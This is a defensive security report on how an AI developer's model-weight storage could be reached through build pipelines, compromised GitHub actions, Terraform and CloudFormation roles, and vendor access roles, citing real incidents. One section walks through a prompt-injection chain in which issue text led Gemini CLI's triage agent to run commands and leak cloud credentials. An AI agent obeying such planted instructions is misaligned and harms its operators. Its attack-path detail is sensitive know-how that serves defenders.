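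### Third-party build steps

Many GitHub workflows use "actions", ready-made steps that other people maintain in their own repositories. One action, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files a code change affects. More than 23,000 repositories used it in March 2025, when an attacker replaced its code.

A workflow can refer to an action by commit or by a movable tag such as `v39`. *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025) reports that an attacker's code appeared in the action on 14 March at 16:57 UTC and that all 361 tagged versions came to include it. Any workflow that used a tag then ran the attacker's code, even though nobody had changed the workflow. The code searched the runner's memory for credentials and printed them in the job's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

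*Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists access keys, personal GitHub tokens, package-publishing tokens and private RSA keys among the secrets at risk. CISA told affected organizations to replace them immediately.

*GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, by Gil, Hahami and colleagues, reconstructs how the attacker moved through several projects to reach tj-actions. In November 2024 a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that finds errors in Java code, put a personal GitHub token into a build job to get around a technical problem. In December the attacker sent a pull request to the job's repository. The job used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which can expose secrets to jobs for outside contributions, and the attacker took the token.

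In March 2025 the attacker used the token to invite a new account to the main SpotBugs repository. The account created a branch that existed for one second, long enough to start a job that collected the repository's secrets. One of them was a token belonging to a maintainer who also worked on reviewdog, a set of build tools. The attacker used that token to move a reviewdog tag to malicious code. tj-actions depended on the tag in its own builds, which let the attacker steal a token with write access to tj-actions.

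Each project along this route had made the ordinary mistake of storing a token that also worked in another repository. None of these tokens was a cloud credential, so a defender whose attack graph covered only the cloud would miss every step before the job that signed in to the cloud.

The first target seems to have been Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company. The attacker had prepared code specifically for one of its public repositories and, less than two hours before the wider attack, obtained a token with write access to that repository. Coinbase said the attack caused no damage. Gil and colleagues could not explain why someone so careful then launched a conspicuous attack on thousands of projects.

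Most of those projects leaked nothing. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports that the security company Endor Labs counted 5,416 repositories that referred to the action. Of these, 614 ran the affected workflow during the attack and 218 (about 4% of the total) leaked secrets. GitGuardian, which also sells security software, counted workflow runs instead of repositories and found signs of exploitation in 276 out of 1,104. Both counts suggest that many users avoided a leak because no job happened to run during the attack or because they had pinned the action to a specific commit.

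Nobody has linked the attack to a weight store, but a similar one could reach Fennick. A deployment job might use this kind of step to work out which infrastructure files to apply, and its memory could then contain deployer's credentials. Fennick's infrastructure repository is private, so printing the credentials in the log would not expose them to the public. But the same code could use them during the job or send them elsewhere.

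The strict trust policy would not have prevented this, because it fixes the version of the deployment workflow but not the versions of the actions that the workflow uses. GitHub now lets an organization require a full commit identifier for every action. Reusable workflows are exempt and can still be referenced by tag, so Fennick has to check those separately.

A pinned action can also rely on other actions by tag. GitHub (2026) acknowledged in March that these indirect dependencies are hard to see, citing the attacks on tj-actions, Nx and trivy-action. It announced a lock file that would record the commit of every direct and indirect dependency, and a job would not start if the code did not match. GitHub planned a public preview within three to six months.

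Even with a lock file, someone has to review the updates. At tj-actions, the attacker disguised the malicious commit as the work of Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies, and added it to a genuine Renovate pull request that the repository merged automatically. If Fennick pinned every action but merged updates without review, pinning would only delay malicious code.

### AI agents that read public messages

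An AI agent in a build job creates a new problem because an outsider may be able to make it run commands just by writing to it, without proposing any code. The best-documented case is Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. Its public GitHub repository used the agent to sort issues, which are users' bug reports and feature requests.

*A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026), published by the security company Pillar Security, describes a five-step chain that could lead from an issue to control of a Google Cloud project.

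1. A stranger opens an issue that contains instructions for the agent. The workflow gives the text to the agent, which can use its tools without a person's approval.
2. The agent follows the instructions and runs a command. The workflow's authors had meant to allow only reading files and printing text, but they had put the list of permitted tools under an old setting name that the software no longer read. Without a list, the agent could run any command.
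3. The command sends out a credentials file that Google's sign-in step had left on the runner. The file lets its holder request OIDC tokens from GitHub, but only while the job is still running.
4. The attacker exchanges an OIDC token for access as the workflow's service account.
5. The service account can impersonate every other service account in the project. One of them has the Editor role, which can change most of the project's resources.

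The job came from the right repository, so a narrower repository condition would have made no difference. A branch condition would probably not have helped either, because GitHub runs jobs started by an issue on the default branch. A condition on the triggering event could have excluded such jobs, but this workflow needed cloud access to do its work.

As in the GDS case, a reviewer would have seen a restriction in the file that had no effect. Google had already fixed a flaw that let the agent ignore its tool list, but the fix applied only to lists under the new setting names. The agent could still ignore a list under the old name.

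Pillar did not run the complete chain against Google's project. A member of Google's bug-reporting program confirmed that the service account had the project-wide permission. Lisichkin then demonstrated the chain in Pillar's own copy of the workflow, after relaxing the system prompt (the model's standing instructions for its task) so that the model would reliably attempt the command. The test therefore shows that the configuration was unsafe, but not how often the original agent would have followed a stranger's instructions.

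An earlier attempt by Lisichkin suggests that success was far from certain. He tried to make the agent read the credentials file and repeat it in the log. The token was more than 3,000 characters long, and he got about 900 of them before the model lost track. He argues that a determined attacker could keep practicing on a private copy until an instruction worked against the real system prompt. This seems plausible, since private attempts take little effort and the target cannot see them, but he did not demonstrate it.

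Google replied that the project was a dedicated sandbox for sorting Gemini CLI issues. An attacker who became Editor there would presumably have found little worth stealing, and nothing in the account suggests a route to Google's model weights. Google had made several mistakes inside the project, but using a sandbox limited the damage they could cause.

Other customers may not have had that protection. The project-wide permission came from a setup script Google supplied to connect Gemini CLI workflows to Google Cloud. A customer who ran the script in a project with other service accounts would have given the agent's account access to all of them. Lisichkin does not say how many customers did so.

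Google made its main fixes within six days of Pillar's report on 11 June 2026 and confirmed in August that the issue was resolved. It tightened the limits on the agent's tools, told the agent to ignore the credentials file, and changed the setup script so that the service account can create tokens only for itself. The changes to tools and permissions matter most, because the ignore rule keeps the file away from the agent's normal file reader but probably would not stop a command that read it directly.

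The new script also might not remove permissions that the old one granted. Customers who ran the old version should look for a project-wide grant of the Service Account Token Creator role and delete it.

Suppose Fennick's second cloud is Google Cloud, and Fennick adds such an agent to its public toolkit repository. If Fennick ran the old script in the project that serves its models, the agent's account could impersonate the account that reads the released weights. The attacker would not need a separate key permission. Fennick should keep the agent in an empty project and give the agent permission only to call a model and write logs.

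### How much do the defenses help?

Disposable runners give each job a clean machine and delete it afterwards. They would have stopped Khan and Stawinski from waiting for other jobs on PyTorch's machines. They do little against a malicious build step or a manipulated agent, either of which can take everything it needs within one job. If Fennick has to run outside contributions on its own machines, it should also remove any cloud role from those machines and separate them from its internal network.

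Requiring approval for every outside contributor takes less effort, and it would have blocked the PyTorch attack if the reviewer had noticed the malicious code. However, GitHub runs jobs with the `pull_request_target` trigger regardless of the approval setting. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) released a public preview of central rules that control who may start workflows and which events may start them. Organizations can use them to forbid `pull_request_target` everywhere. An agent that sorts public issues is harder to protect this way, since it has to respond to strangers to be useful.

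Separating test jobs from deployment jobs probably offers the most protection for the effort. GitHub grants permission to request OIDC tokens at the job level, so every step in the job can use it, including a third-party step that has no reason to contact the cloud. Running the third-party step before the sign-in step doesn't help, because the third-party step can leave a program running until the credentials appear. Fennick could divide its infrastructure pipeline into three jobs, each on a different machine.

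| Job | Code it runs | May request OIDC tokens | Role it can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Proposed changes and third-party test tools | No | None |
| Preview | Infrastructure files, to list what would change | Yes | A role that reads settings but not weights |
| Apply | Approved files, with every step fixed by commit | Yes | Deployer |

Infrastructure tools can run code that the files refer to during the preview job, so a malicious proposal could use the preview role even if nobody approves it. Fennick should assume that anyone who can propose a change can read whatever that role can read.

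Malicious code can still pass from the check job to the apply job if the apply job runs a program that the check job built or restores files from a cache they share. The apply job should get its tools from a trusted source and rebuild anything it needs from the approved files.

Limiting the token permission to the preview and apply jobs takes almost no effort, but anyone with write access to the repository can edit the workflow file and add the permission to another job. The trust policy still has to reject that job, and it can if deployer accepts only the production environment and the approved workflow.

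Limits on outbound traffic can stop stolen credentials from leaving the runner, and monitoring it can reveal an attack. Socket (2025) reports that StepSecurity discovered the tj-actions compromise after detecting an unexpected destination in network traffic. In March 2026 GitHub said its hosted runners had no outbound restrictions. It planned to put a firewall outside the runner's virtual machine, where an intruder with full control of the machine could not turn it off, and expected a public preview within six to nine months.

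Such a firewall has to allow the services the job needs, and attackers can use those services too. The tj-actions code put secrets in GitHub's logs, and Khan and Stawinski controlled PyTorch's machines through GitHub. If Fennick allowed all traffic to AWS's storage service, an intruder could copy files to their own bucket there.

Outbound limits on the runner may not protect the weight store. An intruder in a deployer job could change the bucket and key policies to admit an outside AWS account, then copy the weights from that account. The runner would send AWS only a few small requests, much like those in a normal deployment, and the terabytes of weights would never pass through it.

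## When is the deployment pipeline the real administrator of model storage?

An intruder who can get a change merged into Fennick's infrastructure repository doesn't need to break into a deployer job, because deployer will apply the change as part of its normal work. The repository's files describe the buckets, keys, roles and policies in Fennick's accounts, and the pipeline changes the accounts to match. Because deployer can rewrite the policies on the weight store, it is in effect the store's administrator, even if it cannot read the weight files.

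### From a merged change to readable weights

Suppose one of Fennick's engineers, or an intruder who has taken over the engineer's GitHub account, wants the weights. That person edits an infrastructure file, a colleague approves the edit without noticing its effect, and someone merges it. The next pipeline run applies it. Several different edits would help the attacker reach the weights.

| Edit to the infrastructure files | Effect after the next run |
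|---|---|
| The bucket policy admits another role in the weights account | That role can read the stored objects if it can also use the key |
| The key policy admits the same role | Together with the first edit, that role can read the weights |
| Archiver's trust policy admits a new principal | The new principal gets archiver's access to both the bucket and the key |
| A new role has administrator permissions and trusts the engineer | The engineer can do almost anything in the account |
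| Deployer's own trust policy loses its conditions | Jobs from unreviewed branches can use deployer and make any of the other changes |

The edit to the bucket policy works even if the role's own permission policy never mentions the bucket. According to SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), which introduces a tool for building attack graphs of AWS accounts, either policy can grant access on its own when the role and the bucket are in the same account. If they are in different accounts, both policies have to allow the request.

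Access to an AWS encryption key starts with the key policy. If that policy delegates authority to the whole account, any role in the account can use the key once the role's own permission policy allows it. A pipeline that creates roles can also write that permission policy.

Fennick could instead write a key policy that names only archiver and server, and let only a key administrator outside the pipeline change it. An edit to the bucket policy would then expose nothing. But deployer could still change archiver's trust policy without changing the bucket or the key. Restricting the key policy therefore works only if deployer also cannot change the roles it names.

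### Who holds this power?

Fennick's records might list three administrators for the weights account. The eight people who can change the infrastructure repository also belong on that list, although the review rule requires each of them to get another person's approval. The approvers belong on it too, even those with no AWS account.

People who maintain the deployment workflow have less direct power, because the deployer role's trust policy accepts only one commit of that workflow. But the trust policy is in the infrastructure repository, so whoever approves a change to the accepted commit is approving new code to run with an administrator's permissions.

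Outsiders can also be on the list. Infrastructure files often import modules (reusable bundles of other infrastructure files) and providers (plugins that make the requests to each cloud). BoostSecurity's *Erosion of Trust* warns that Terraform fetches modules by version number, with no cryptographic guarantee that their contents are unchanged. A reviewer could approve the preview of a harmless change, but if the pipeline generates a new preview seconds later when it applies the change, the new one could behave differently. Fennick could keep approved modules in a private registry, as HashiCorp suggests, but anyone who could publish to that registry would then have the same power.

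### What can a plan do before anyone reviews it?

Terraform's init step downloads the modules and providers, plan works out what would change, and apply makes the changes. Many teams run a plan automatically on every pull request so that reviewers can see the effect of a change before they approve it. The plan therefore runs on files that nobody has reviewed.

A Terraform plan can execute code. Terraform files can include an external data source, which gets a value by starting a program on the runner. If the program's inputs are already known, Terraform starts it during the plan, according to trackr.live's *Plan Before Review* (2026). The program can then use any credentials the plan job holds.

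HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, considers this normal behavior. Its *HCP Terraform security model* states that permission to start a plan is equivalent to write permission for security purposes, because plans and applies can both run arbitrary code with access to the same variables and records. The separate plan permission protects against accidental runs but not malicious users. Pen Test Partners, a security-testing company, also found that a token with only the plan permission can be enough to run code on the machine running Terraform.

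Even `terraform init`, which HashiCorp intends only to install dependencies, has been unsafe. *Terraform Allows Arbitrary File Write During Init Operation*, published by HashiCorp, describes a flaw, fixed in version 1.5.7, that let an attacker use malicious files to write to arbitrary places on the machine.

GitHub's limits on pull requests from forks don't apply to pull requests from branches in the same repository. Similarly, HCP Terraform doesn't automatically plan changes from forks, but if one of Fennick's eight engineers opens a pull request from an ordinary branch, it plans the change by default, without checking whether the engineer has any permissions in HCP Terraform.

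If Fennick ran such a plan with deployer's credentials, one engineer could control the weight store before anyone else had seen the change. The strict trust policy prevents this by rejecting pull-request jobs. The danger is that someone will fix a failing preview by letting it assume deployer or another role with nearly the same permissions.

### Secrets in state files

Terraform records everything it has created in a state file, which it compares with the infrastructure files to work out what to change. The state can include secrets such as database passwords, and HCP Terraform keeps every past version of it. Marking a variable as sensitive hides it in the web interface, but a plan can still read it. HashiCorp also warns that Terraform removes secrets from logs only on a best-effort basis.

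Fennick's state files might contain a password or key for a system that can reach the weights, such as one in the second cloud, though the weights themselves would be far too large to store there. A plan role with few permissions of its own could then read a credential with many more. An attack graph should therefore include edges from everyone who can run a plan to everything the secrets in the state would give access to.

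### Deployment services with a stronger role

CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code service, creates a set of resources, called a stack, from a description. By default, it acts with the permissions of whoever made the request, according to AWS's *Configuring least-privilege permissions to use CloudFormation*. If the customer attaches a service role to the stack, CloudFormation instead uses that role's permissions for every operation on the stack.

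Attaching a service role to a CloudFormation stack lets an engineer update an application without direct access to the resources behind it. But anyone who can update the stack can then use its service role. AWS's *CloudFormation service role* warns that this is true even of users without `iam:PassRole`, the permission that normally controls who can hand a role to a service. Nobody can remove the service role once the stack has been created.

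Suppose Fennick's publisher role could update a single stack in the build account, and an administrator had once given that stack a service role with full permissions. A toolkit job could then use publisher to control the whole build account, although publisher's own policy would list only permission to update that stack.

### The nx compromise

An attack on Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, led to the best-documented case of a deployment role creating its own administrator. Nx's packages had about 6 million installs a week. On 21 August 2025 the project added a workflow that checked pull request titles. The workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger and inserted the title into a shell command, so a stranger could run code by putting it in the title of a pull request.

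Adnan Khan, one of the researchers in the PyTorch case, pointed out the flaw publicly that evening, according to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*. The Nx team tried to undo the change the next day, but the vulnerable workflow remained accessible, and an attacker used it on 24 August.

*S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for Nx, explains that the workflow's GitHub token could write to the repository. GitHub had made read-only tokens the default for new repositories in February 2023, but Nx's repository was older and still had the previous default. The attacker used the token to create a branch with an altered script, then started the publishing workflow on that branch. This gave the attacker a token for publishing to npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. On 26 August the attacker published malicious versions of Nx, which stayed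 available for four hours.

Nx required designated owners to review every pull request, but the attacker didn't need to merge one. In a statement in *MAL-2025-41436*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, the maintainers called the publishing workflow "our most permissive pipeline" and said they had taken great care that only their team could use it. The attacker started it with a token from a much less important workflow.

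### UNC6426

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes what then happened to one company that used Nx. An employee opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, which triggered an update and ran the malware. The malware tried to use an AI tool on the employee's machine to search for files, and it stole the employee's GitHub token. Google attributes the attack on Nx and the first use of the stolen token to an unknown group. It says a group it calls UNC6426 later broke into the company's cloud.

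| Time since the first compromise | What the attackers did | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Uploaded the token to a public repository and used it to enter the company's GitHub environment | The token worked well beyond the employee's own project |
| Two days | Ran malicious build jobs that collected the credentials of a GitHub service account | Build jobs could read those credentials |
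| Three days | Used the service account to get temporary AWS credentials for a deployment role through OIDC | The role trusted the company's GitHub jobs |
| Within 72 hours | Deployed a CloudFormation stack that created a role with full administrator permissions | The deployment role had standing permission to create such roles |
| After that | Read files in the company's storage, decrypted application keys, deleted production servers and databases, and made internal repositories public | The new role could do almost anything in the account |

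CloudFormation requires the caller to acknowledge that a stack will create roles, but the attackers could supply that acknowledgement themselves. They did not need a flaw in AWS or a stored AWS key. Google does not say whether the deployment role could read the storage itself, but this made little difference because the role could create another that could. Google also does not say which conditions the deployment role's trust policy checked. An exact condition on the branch or environment might have blocked the malicious job.

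The company noticed the attack three days after the first compromise and quickly removed the intruders, but they had already read files and destroyed systems. That response would be too slow to protect stored weights, because a terabyte can be copied out in under 14 minutes over a fast connection. The victim was an ordinary cloud customer, and Google's description of the attack does not mention model weights. The same steps would work against an AI developer whose deployment role had similar permissions and managed the account holding the weights.

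In another 2025 attack, a group that Google links to North Korea with moderate confidence changed a cryptocurrency company's build platform so that it printed access tokens in its logs. One token belonged to a powerful deployment account, which the group used to reach more sensitive systems before stealing several million dollars. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) describes another series of attacks, in which malicious npm packages stole developers' credentials and used them to enter cloud accounts. Later versions of that malware took OIDC tokens directly from build runners' memory.

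### A separate pipeline for the weights account

Fennick would probably gain most from giving the weights account its own repository, pipeline and deployer, with only a few people able to merge changes. The account should rarely need new resources, so most engineers would hardly notice the separation. The pipeline should also have its own machines, as HashiCorp recommends for sensitive work.

One objection is that somebody has to create the new pipeline's role before the pipeline can run. In the forum thread *Terraform Cloud provider credentials*, an engineer who manages such roles in a separate Terraform configuration says the configuration has to be set up by hand the first time. Fennick would have to keep a powerful human account for that setup and for repairs.

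The two pipelines would also depend on each other. Archiver is in the weights account but trusts a role in the training account, so if one team replaced that role, saving weights could fail until the other team updated archiver's trust policy. Engineers may then ask for one pipeline that can change both accounts, which would restore the original problem.

### Read-only roles for plans

HCP Terraform's tokens show whether a run is planning or applying, so AWS customers can use a role with fewer permissions for plans. AWS provides sample trust policies that check the phase. The samples accept any workspace in the customer's organization, so Fennick should also name the workspace in the trust policies for roles that can access the weight store.

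The separation between plan and apply roles is easy to lose. According to HashiCorp, applies without their own role fall back to a shared one, which needs enough permissions to make changes. If plans also lack their own role, they use the same powerful role. The separation also depends on HashiCorp labeling each run correctly. HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform Dynamic Credentials failure to assume role based on run phase* (2024) records a fault that put the wrong phase in the credentials. The fault was safe in that it stopped runs from assuming their roles, but a plan mislabeled as an apply could get the stronger role.

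A "read-only" role can be enough to steal weights, so the plan role should not be able to read the bucket's objects or use the key.

Engineers also want an apply to make exactly the changes the reviewer saw. Terraform can do this by saving the plan and applying the saved copy, but switching roles between the two steps can be awkward. A forum user who manages several AWS accounts describes this difficulty in *How can we change provider settings during terraform apply with plan files?* One reply points to temporary variables that the user supplies again when applying the plan, so switching roles may be possible with extra work.

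Fennick could avoid running plans on unreviewed files. *Pipeline Security Considerations*, by lonegunmanb, notes that formatting checks and static analysis don't need cloud credentials. Those checks could run first, and the plan could wait for an initial review. The first reviewer would then have to judge the change without a plan showing its effect.

### Limits on creating roles

Google recommends removing the pipeline's standing permission to create roles or attach policies to them, and granting it temporarily after a second approval. It says this would have significantly delayed the attackers in the UNC6426 case or blocked their route entirely. New services often need new roles, though, so engineers would wait for approval more often. To avoid the wait, some would probably reuse an existing role that has more permissions than the new service needs.

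For a pipeline that only maintains existing infrastructure, Google also suggests allowing stack updates but not stack creation. This limit is weaker than it seems, because an update can add a role to an existing stack, and the pipeline can use the stack's service role to do so if that service role is powerful enough.

A permissions boundary, which caps what a role's own permission policy can grant, is harder to get around. AWS's *Best practices for configuring identity-based policies for least-privilege CloudFormation access* recommends boundaries against this kind of escalation. In SpecterOps's example, a deployment role's permission policy lets it pass any role to a service, but the role can't do so because its boundary doesn't include that permission. Fennick could require every role that deployer creates to have a boundary that excludes the weights bucket and key.

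But deployer must not be able to remove those boundaries, and the boundaries on new roles would not stop deployer from changing the policies on archiver, the bucket or the key.

### Two-person approval

Requiring approval before merging would stop a lone engineer from using the changes in the first table, provided the reviewer understood them. Xebia, a technology consultancy, says the vulnerable Nx workflow appears to have been generated with an AI coding tool, and that none of the people involved recognized the danger. A second reviewer who also didn't know about the danger would have added little protection.

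After the attack, Nx replaced its stored npm token with OIDC and began requiring a person to approve each release with two-factor authentication. The approval may matter more, because an attacker who can start the publishing workflow on their own branch might be able to get a valid OIDC token there. Fennick should likewise require approval both before the merge and immediately before deployer runs.

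Reviewing plans causes delays, especially for an urgent repair at night. Reviewers who see dozens of routine plans a week may also stop reading them closely. Fennick could require a security specialist only for plans that affect the weights bucket, its key or the roles that can use them. An automated policy check could flag those plans, but HashiCorp describes its checks as guardrails and not a security boundary, because malicious code in the files can get around them.

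### Organization-level denials

AWS customers can also set limits above the account, through service control policies. SpecterOps explains that one unconditional denial there overrides every permission in the account. Fennick's security team could prevent everyone in the weights account except one closely guarded role from changing the bucket policy, the key policy or the policies on archiver and server. Deployer could still manage everything else, but a bad merge could not give anyone access to the weight store.

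These policies apply only to roles and users in Fennick's own organization. If the bucket and key policies allow an outside account, Fennick needs a resource control policy to block it. Google similarly recommends a perimeter around critical data, and says a perimeter would have stopped the attacker from taking data out with either the stolen deployment role or the new administrator role.

The main objection to a denial is that it also blocks legitimate work. If the guarded role were unavailable during an outage, nobody in the weights account could repair a broken bucket policy, and releases to the second cloud might stop. Fennick would need to test an emergency procedure and limit who could use it.

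Many companies also manage their organization-level policies through infrastructure as code. If Fennick kept them in the infrastructure repository, one merged change could remove the denial and the next could open the bucket. The policies need a separate repository, with a pipeline that deployer cannot change and approvers who don't also approve the changes deployer applies.

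## What can outside vendors read through the roles they are given?

Fennick's monitoring vendor uses the monitor role, which can read settings and metrics. The role's permission policy, which an engineer may have picked from a list, determines whether the vendor can also read the weights. Monitor looks much safer than deployer because it cannot change any policy, but Fennick doesn't control the people and software that use it.

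### How a vendor gets its role

Security, cost, data and monitoring vendors all receive access in much the same way. As AWS describes it, the vendor gives the customer its AWS account number, an external ID (a value that identifies the customer) and a list of the permissions it needs. The customer creates a role that trusts the vendor's account and sends back the role's identifier. From then on, the vendor's service can request temporary credentials for the role whenever it needs data. (Some vendors use OIDC tokens instead.)

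A customer can give a vendor access through an AWS role that trusts only the vendor's account. The role rejects requests from any other account, and the customer and vendor share no secret. Praetorian contrasts this with Google Cloud and Azure, where vendors get access through key-based service accounts.

The weakness is that many customers trust the same vendor account. A vendor with 2,000 customers stores at least 2,000 role identifiers and runs a service that can use all of them. An intruder who controls that service can use each role in turn, even if every customer wrote its trust policy correctly.

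Fennick could narrow its trust policy by naming one role in the vendor's account instead of the whole account. That would keep out an intruder who had taken over an unrelated part of the vendor's systems, but not one who had reached the service that collects customers' data.

### Hardy's compiler

A vendor can also expose a customer's data when no one has broken into its systems, by using its access on behalf of the wrong customer. This is a case of the confused deputy problem, named after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

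Tymshare's users ran a shared compiler, and each could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

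Hardy argues that the code was correct when Tymshare wrote it and became wrong only when the compiler received the extra permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Checking file names wouldn't have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reasons to write there.

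Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have needed one for the billing file and would not have had it.

### The confused deputy on AWS

A cloud vendor has a separate source of authority for each customer. Suppose Fennick's trust policy for its monitor role names the vendor's account and sets no other condition.

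1. A stranger signs up with the vendor as an ordinary customer.
2. The vendor's setup form asks for a role identifier, and the stranger enters monitor's.
3. The vendor's service requests credentials for monitor. The request comes from the account that Fennick trusts, so AWS issues them.
4. The service collects Fennick's settings and shows them to the stranger.

The stranger needs the role's identifier, which AWS Community suggests they could get through social engineering. Guessing it may be easier, because it consists mainly of the customer's account number and the role's name, and a vendor may tell all its customers to use the same name.

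An external ID stops this attack. The vendor assigns a different ID to each customer and sends that ID whenever it requests the customer's role. Fennick adds a condition to monitor's trust policy that accepts only Fennick's ID. In the table, the vendor has assigned `F-7041` to Fennick and `S-9318` to the stranger.

| Who is behind the request | AWS account that sends it | External ID sent | Result |
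|---|---|---|---|
| Fennick, through the vendor's product | The vendor's | `F-7041` | AWS issues credentials |
| The stranger, through the vendor's product | The vendor's | `S-9318` | AWS refuses because the ID is wrong |
| The stranger, calling AWS directly | The stranger's | `F-7041` | AWS refuses because Fennick doesn't trust the account |
| An intruder in the vendor's systems | The vendor's | `F-7041` | AWS issues credentials |

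The external ID works like Tymshare's added system call, since it states whose authority the vendor is using.

AWS says that the vendor must generate the IDs and that no two customers may have the same one. If customers could choose their own, the stranger could enter Fennick's ID along with Fennick's role, and AWS would treat the request as normal. AWS also recommends a separate ID for each AWS account, so Fennick would have three.

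AWS tells customers not to use an external ID that someone could guess, but it also says the ID is not a secret and that anyone with permission to view the role can see it. Panther, a security vendor, says external IDs only need to be unique. That is right if the vendor assigns them, because a customer who learns another's ID can't submit it as their own. If the vendor lets customers choose their IDs, secrecy matters, but Fennick couldn't rely on it because any other vendor with permission to view its roles could read the ID.

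A trust policy doesn't have to include an external ID. AWS advises vendors to test each new role with and without the correct ID, and not to store the role if it works without one. A vendor that runs this test can catch a customer's failure to require the ID, but Fennick should still check trust policies for the external ID condition, since an attack-path tool may not take it into account.

Each Panther customer's trust policy names the AWS account number of that customer's own Panther account, so a request made for another customer would come from the wrong account. Panther uses this check instead of external IDs. Separate accounts may also contain some breaches, because an intruder in one would not automatically have access to the others. They would help less against someone who controlled the system Panther uses to manage them all.

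For model weights, a confused deputy attack is probably less dangerous than a breach of the vendor. An outsider who tricks the vendor's service into using the customer's role sees only what the vendor's product displays, and a monitoring product is unlikely to offer a terabyte file for download. An intruder in the vendor's systems can use every permission the role has. The external ID doesn't stop the intruder because the vendor's service has the correct ID and sends it automatically.

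### Can a read-only vendor read the weights?

AWS supplies ready-made policies that a customer can attach to a vendor's role. Three of them sound similar but give very different access to stored files.

| Policy | Can it read stored objects? | Can it use a key to decrypt them? |
|---|---|---|
| ReadOnlyAccess | Yes, in every ordinary bucket in the account | No |
| ViewOnlyAccess | No, it covers lists and basic metadata | No |
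| SecurityAudit | No, it covers configuration data and logs | No |

The July 2026 version of AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess* policy allows every action that begins with `Get` or `List` in S3, AWS's object storage service. One of these, `GetObject`, returns a file's contents. AWS warns that users with this policy can read data in storage, and recommends ViewOnlyAccess to customers who don't want that. For encryption keys, the May 2026 text from AWS includes only actions that begin with `Describe`, `Get` or `List`, none of which can decrypt data.

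If monitor has ReadOnlyAccess in the weights account, whether the vendor can read the weights therefore depends on the key. The next table assumes that the bucket's own policy doesn't block monitor.

| Encryption of the weights | Can monitor read them with ReadOnlyAccess alone? |
|---|---|
| Key managed by the storage service | Yes |
| Key that AWS manages in the key service | Yes |
| Customer-managed key, with a policy that delegates authority to the account | No |
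| Customer-managed key, with a policy that admits only archiver and server | No |
| Customer-managed key, with a policy that lets every role in the account decrypt | Yes |

The second row covers the key that AWS can create for S3 in the customer's key service. AWS writes that key's policy, which lets anyone in the account use the key through S3 if they are allowed to read the object. An engineer who sees the key in the key service might wrongly assume that readers need a separate permission to use it. Fennick can decide who can decrypt only if it uses a customer-managed key.

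The setup in the third row is also fragile. Suppose the vendor needs to read encrypted logs, so an engineer lets the monitor role decrypt with any key in the account. The role already has permission to read every object, so it can now read the weights as well. The request about logs was reasonable, and the engineer might have approved it without ever looking at the weights bucket. The same mistake would not expose the weights under the fourth row's key policy, because that policy doesn't delegate authority to the account.

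(On Google Cloud, a customer-managed key would not block a vendor that can read the objects.)

Weights may also exist outside the weight store. ReadOnlyAccess lets its holder download private container images, and some teams put a model's weights into the image that serves it. If Fennick did this, monitor could get the weights from the build account even if the weight store was well protected. The training account might also hold temporary copies under a less restrictive key.

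AWS can change what these policies allow, and customers can't edit a policy that AWS maintains. AWS published three new versions of ReadOnlyAccess between 18 May and 21 July 2026. Tenable, a security company, found that a policy for reading CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, let its holder read objects in every bucket. That finding is old and the policy may have changed since, but Fennick should check a policy's text instead of relying on its name.

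The SecurityAudit policy is safer for the weights but can still expose credentials. In an assessment of the policy's risks, Trestman advises teams never to put secrets directly into CloudFormation templates. A vendor that can view roles and their policies can also map much of the attack graph, including which repository the deployer role trusts. An intruder could use that map to choose a target in Fennick's build system.

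### How often do vendors get too much access?

The best figures come from the 2024 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, which examined the AWS roles that organizations had given to outside vendors. Datadog found that 10% of these integrations allowed the vendor to read all data in the account or take over the account completely. Only 2% failed to require an external ID.

These figures fit the view that a vendor breach matters more than the confused deputy. Most customers had protected themselves against other customers of the same vendor, but integrations with dangerous permissions were five times as common as integrations without an external ID. Datadog receives roles from its customers, so it knows the subject well but isn't a neutral observer. It did not report separately on AI developers, who may protect the accounts that hold their weights better than the average account.

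Praetorian has also written about flaws in how vendors use these roles. Customers can't see most flaws on the vendor's side, such as a setup form that accepts another customer's external ID. Fennick could test for that flaw by opening two accounts with the vendor and trying to connect one account to the other's role.

### Breaches through a vendor

The August 2025 thefts through Drift, a sales chat tool owned by Salesloft, show how many customers one vendor can expose. Google's threat intelligence group reported that attackers copied data from customers' Salesforce accounts using stolen OAuth tokens, which let one application act in another on a customer's behalf. The group thought the thefts might have affected more than 700 organizations. Several of the known victims were security companies.

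The attackers did not use cross-account roles, so this isn't a direct example of the risk at Fennick. But Salesloft later said that the attackers had first entered its GitHub account and then taken the tokens from Drift's AWS environment. If Drift had instead used roles in its customers' AWS accounts, that environment would have contained an identity those customers trusted, and the attackers might have been able to use the roles without stealing any tokens.

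Google also reported that the attackers searched the stolen data for AWS keys and passwords. A vendor with no role in Fennick's cloud could therefore still expose credentials for it if Fennick's staff had put them in a sales record or support request.

A smaller vendor breach affected OpenAI in November 2025. OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had taken data about some of its API customers, including names and email addresses, from Mixpanel, a web analytics company. OpenAI had sent Mixpanel the data, so the intruder didn't need access to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI said the intruder did not gain any through the breach. Nobody seems to have publicly reported a theft of model weights through a vendor's cross-account role.

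### Metadata-only permissions

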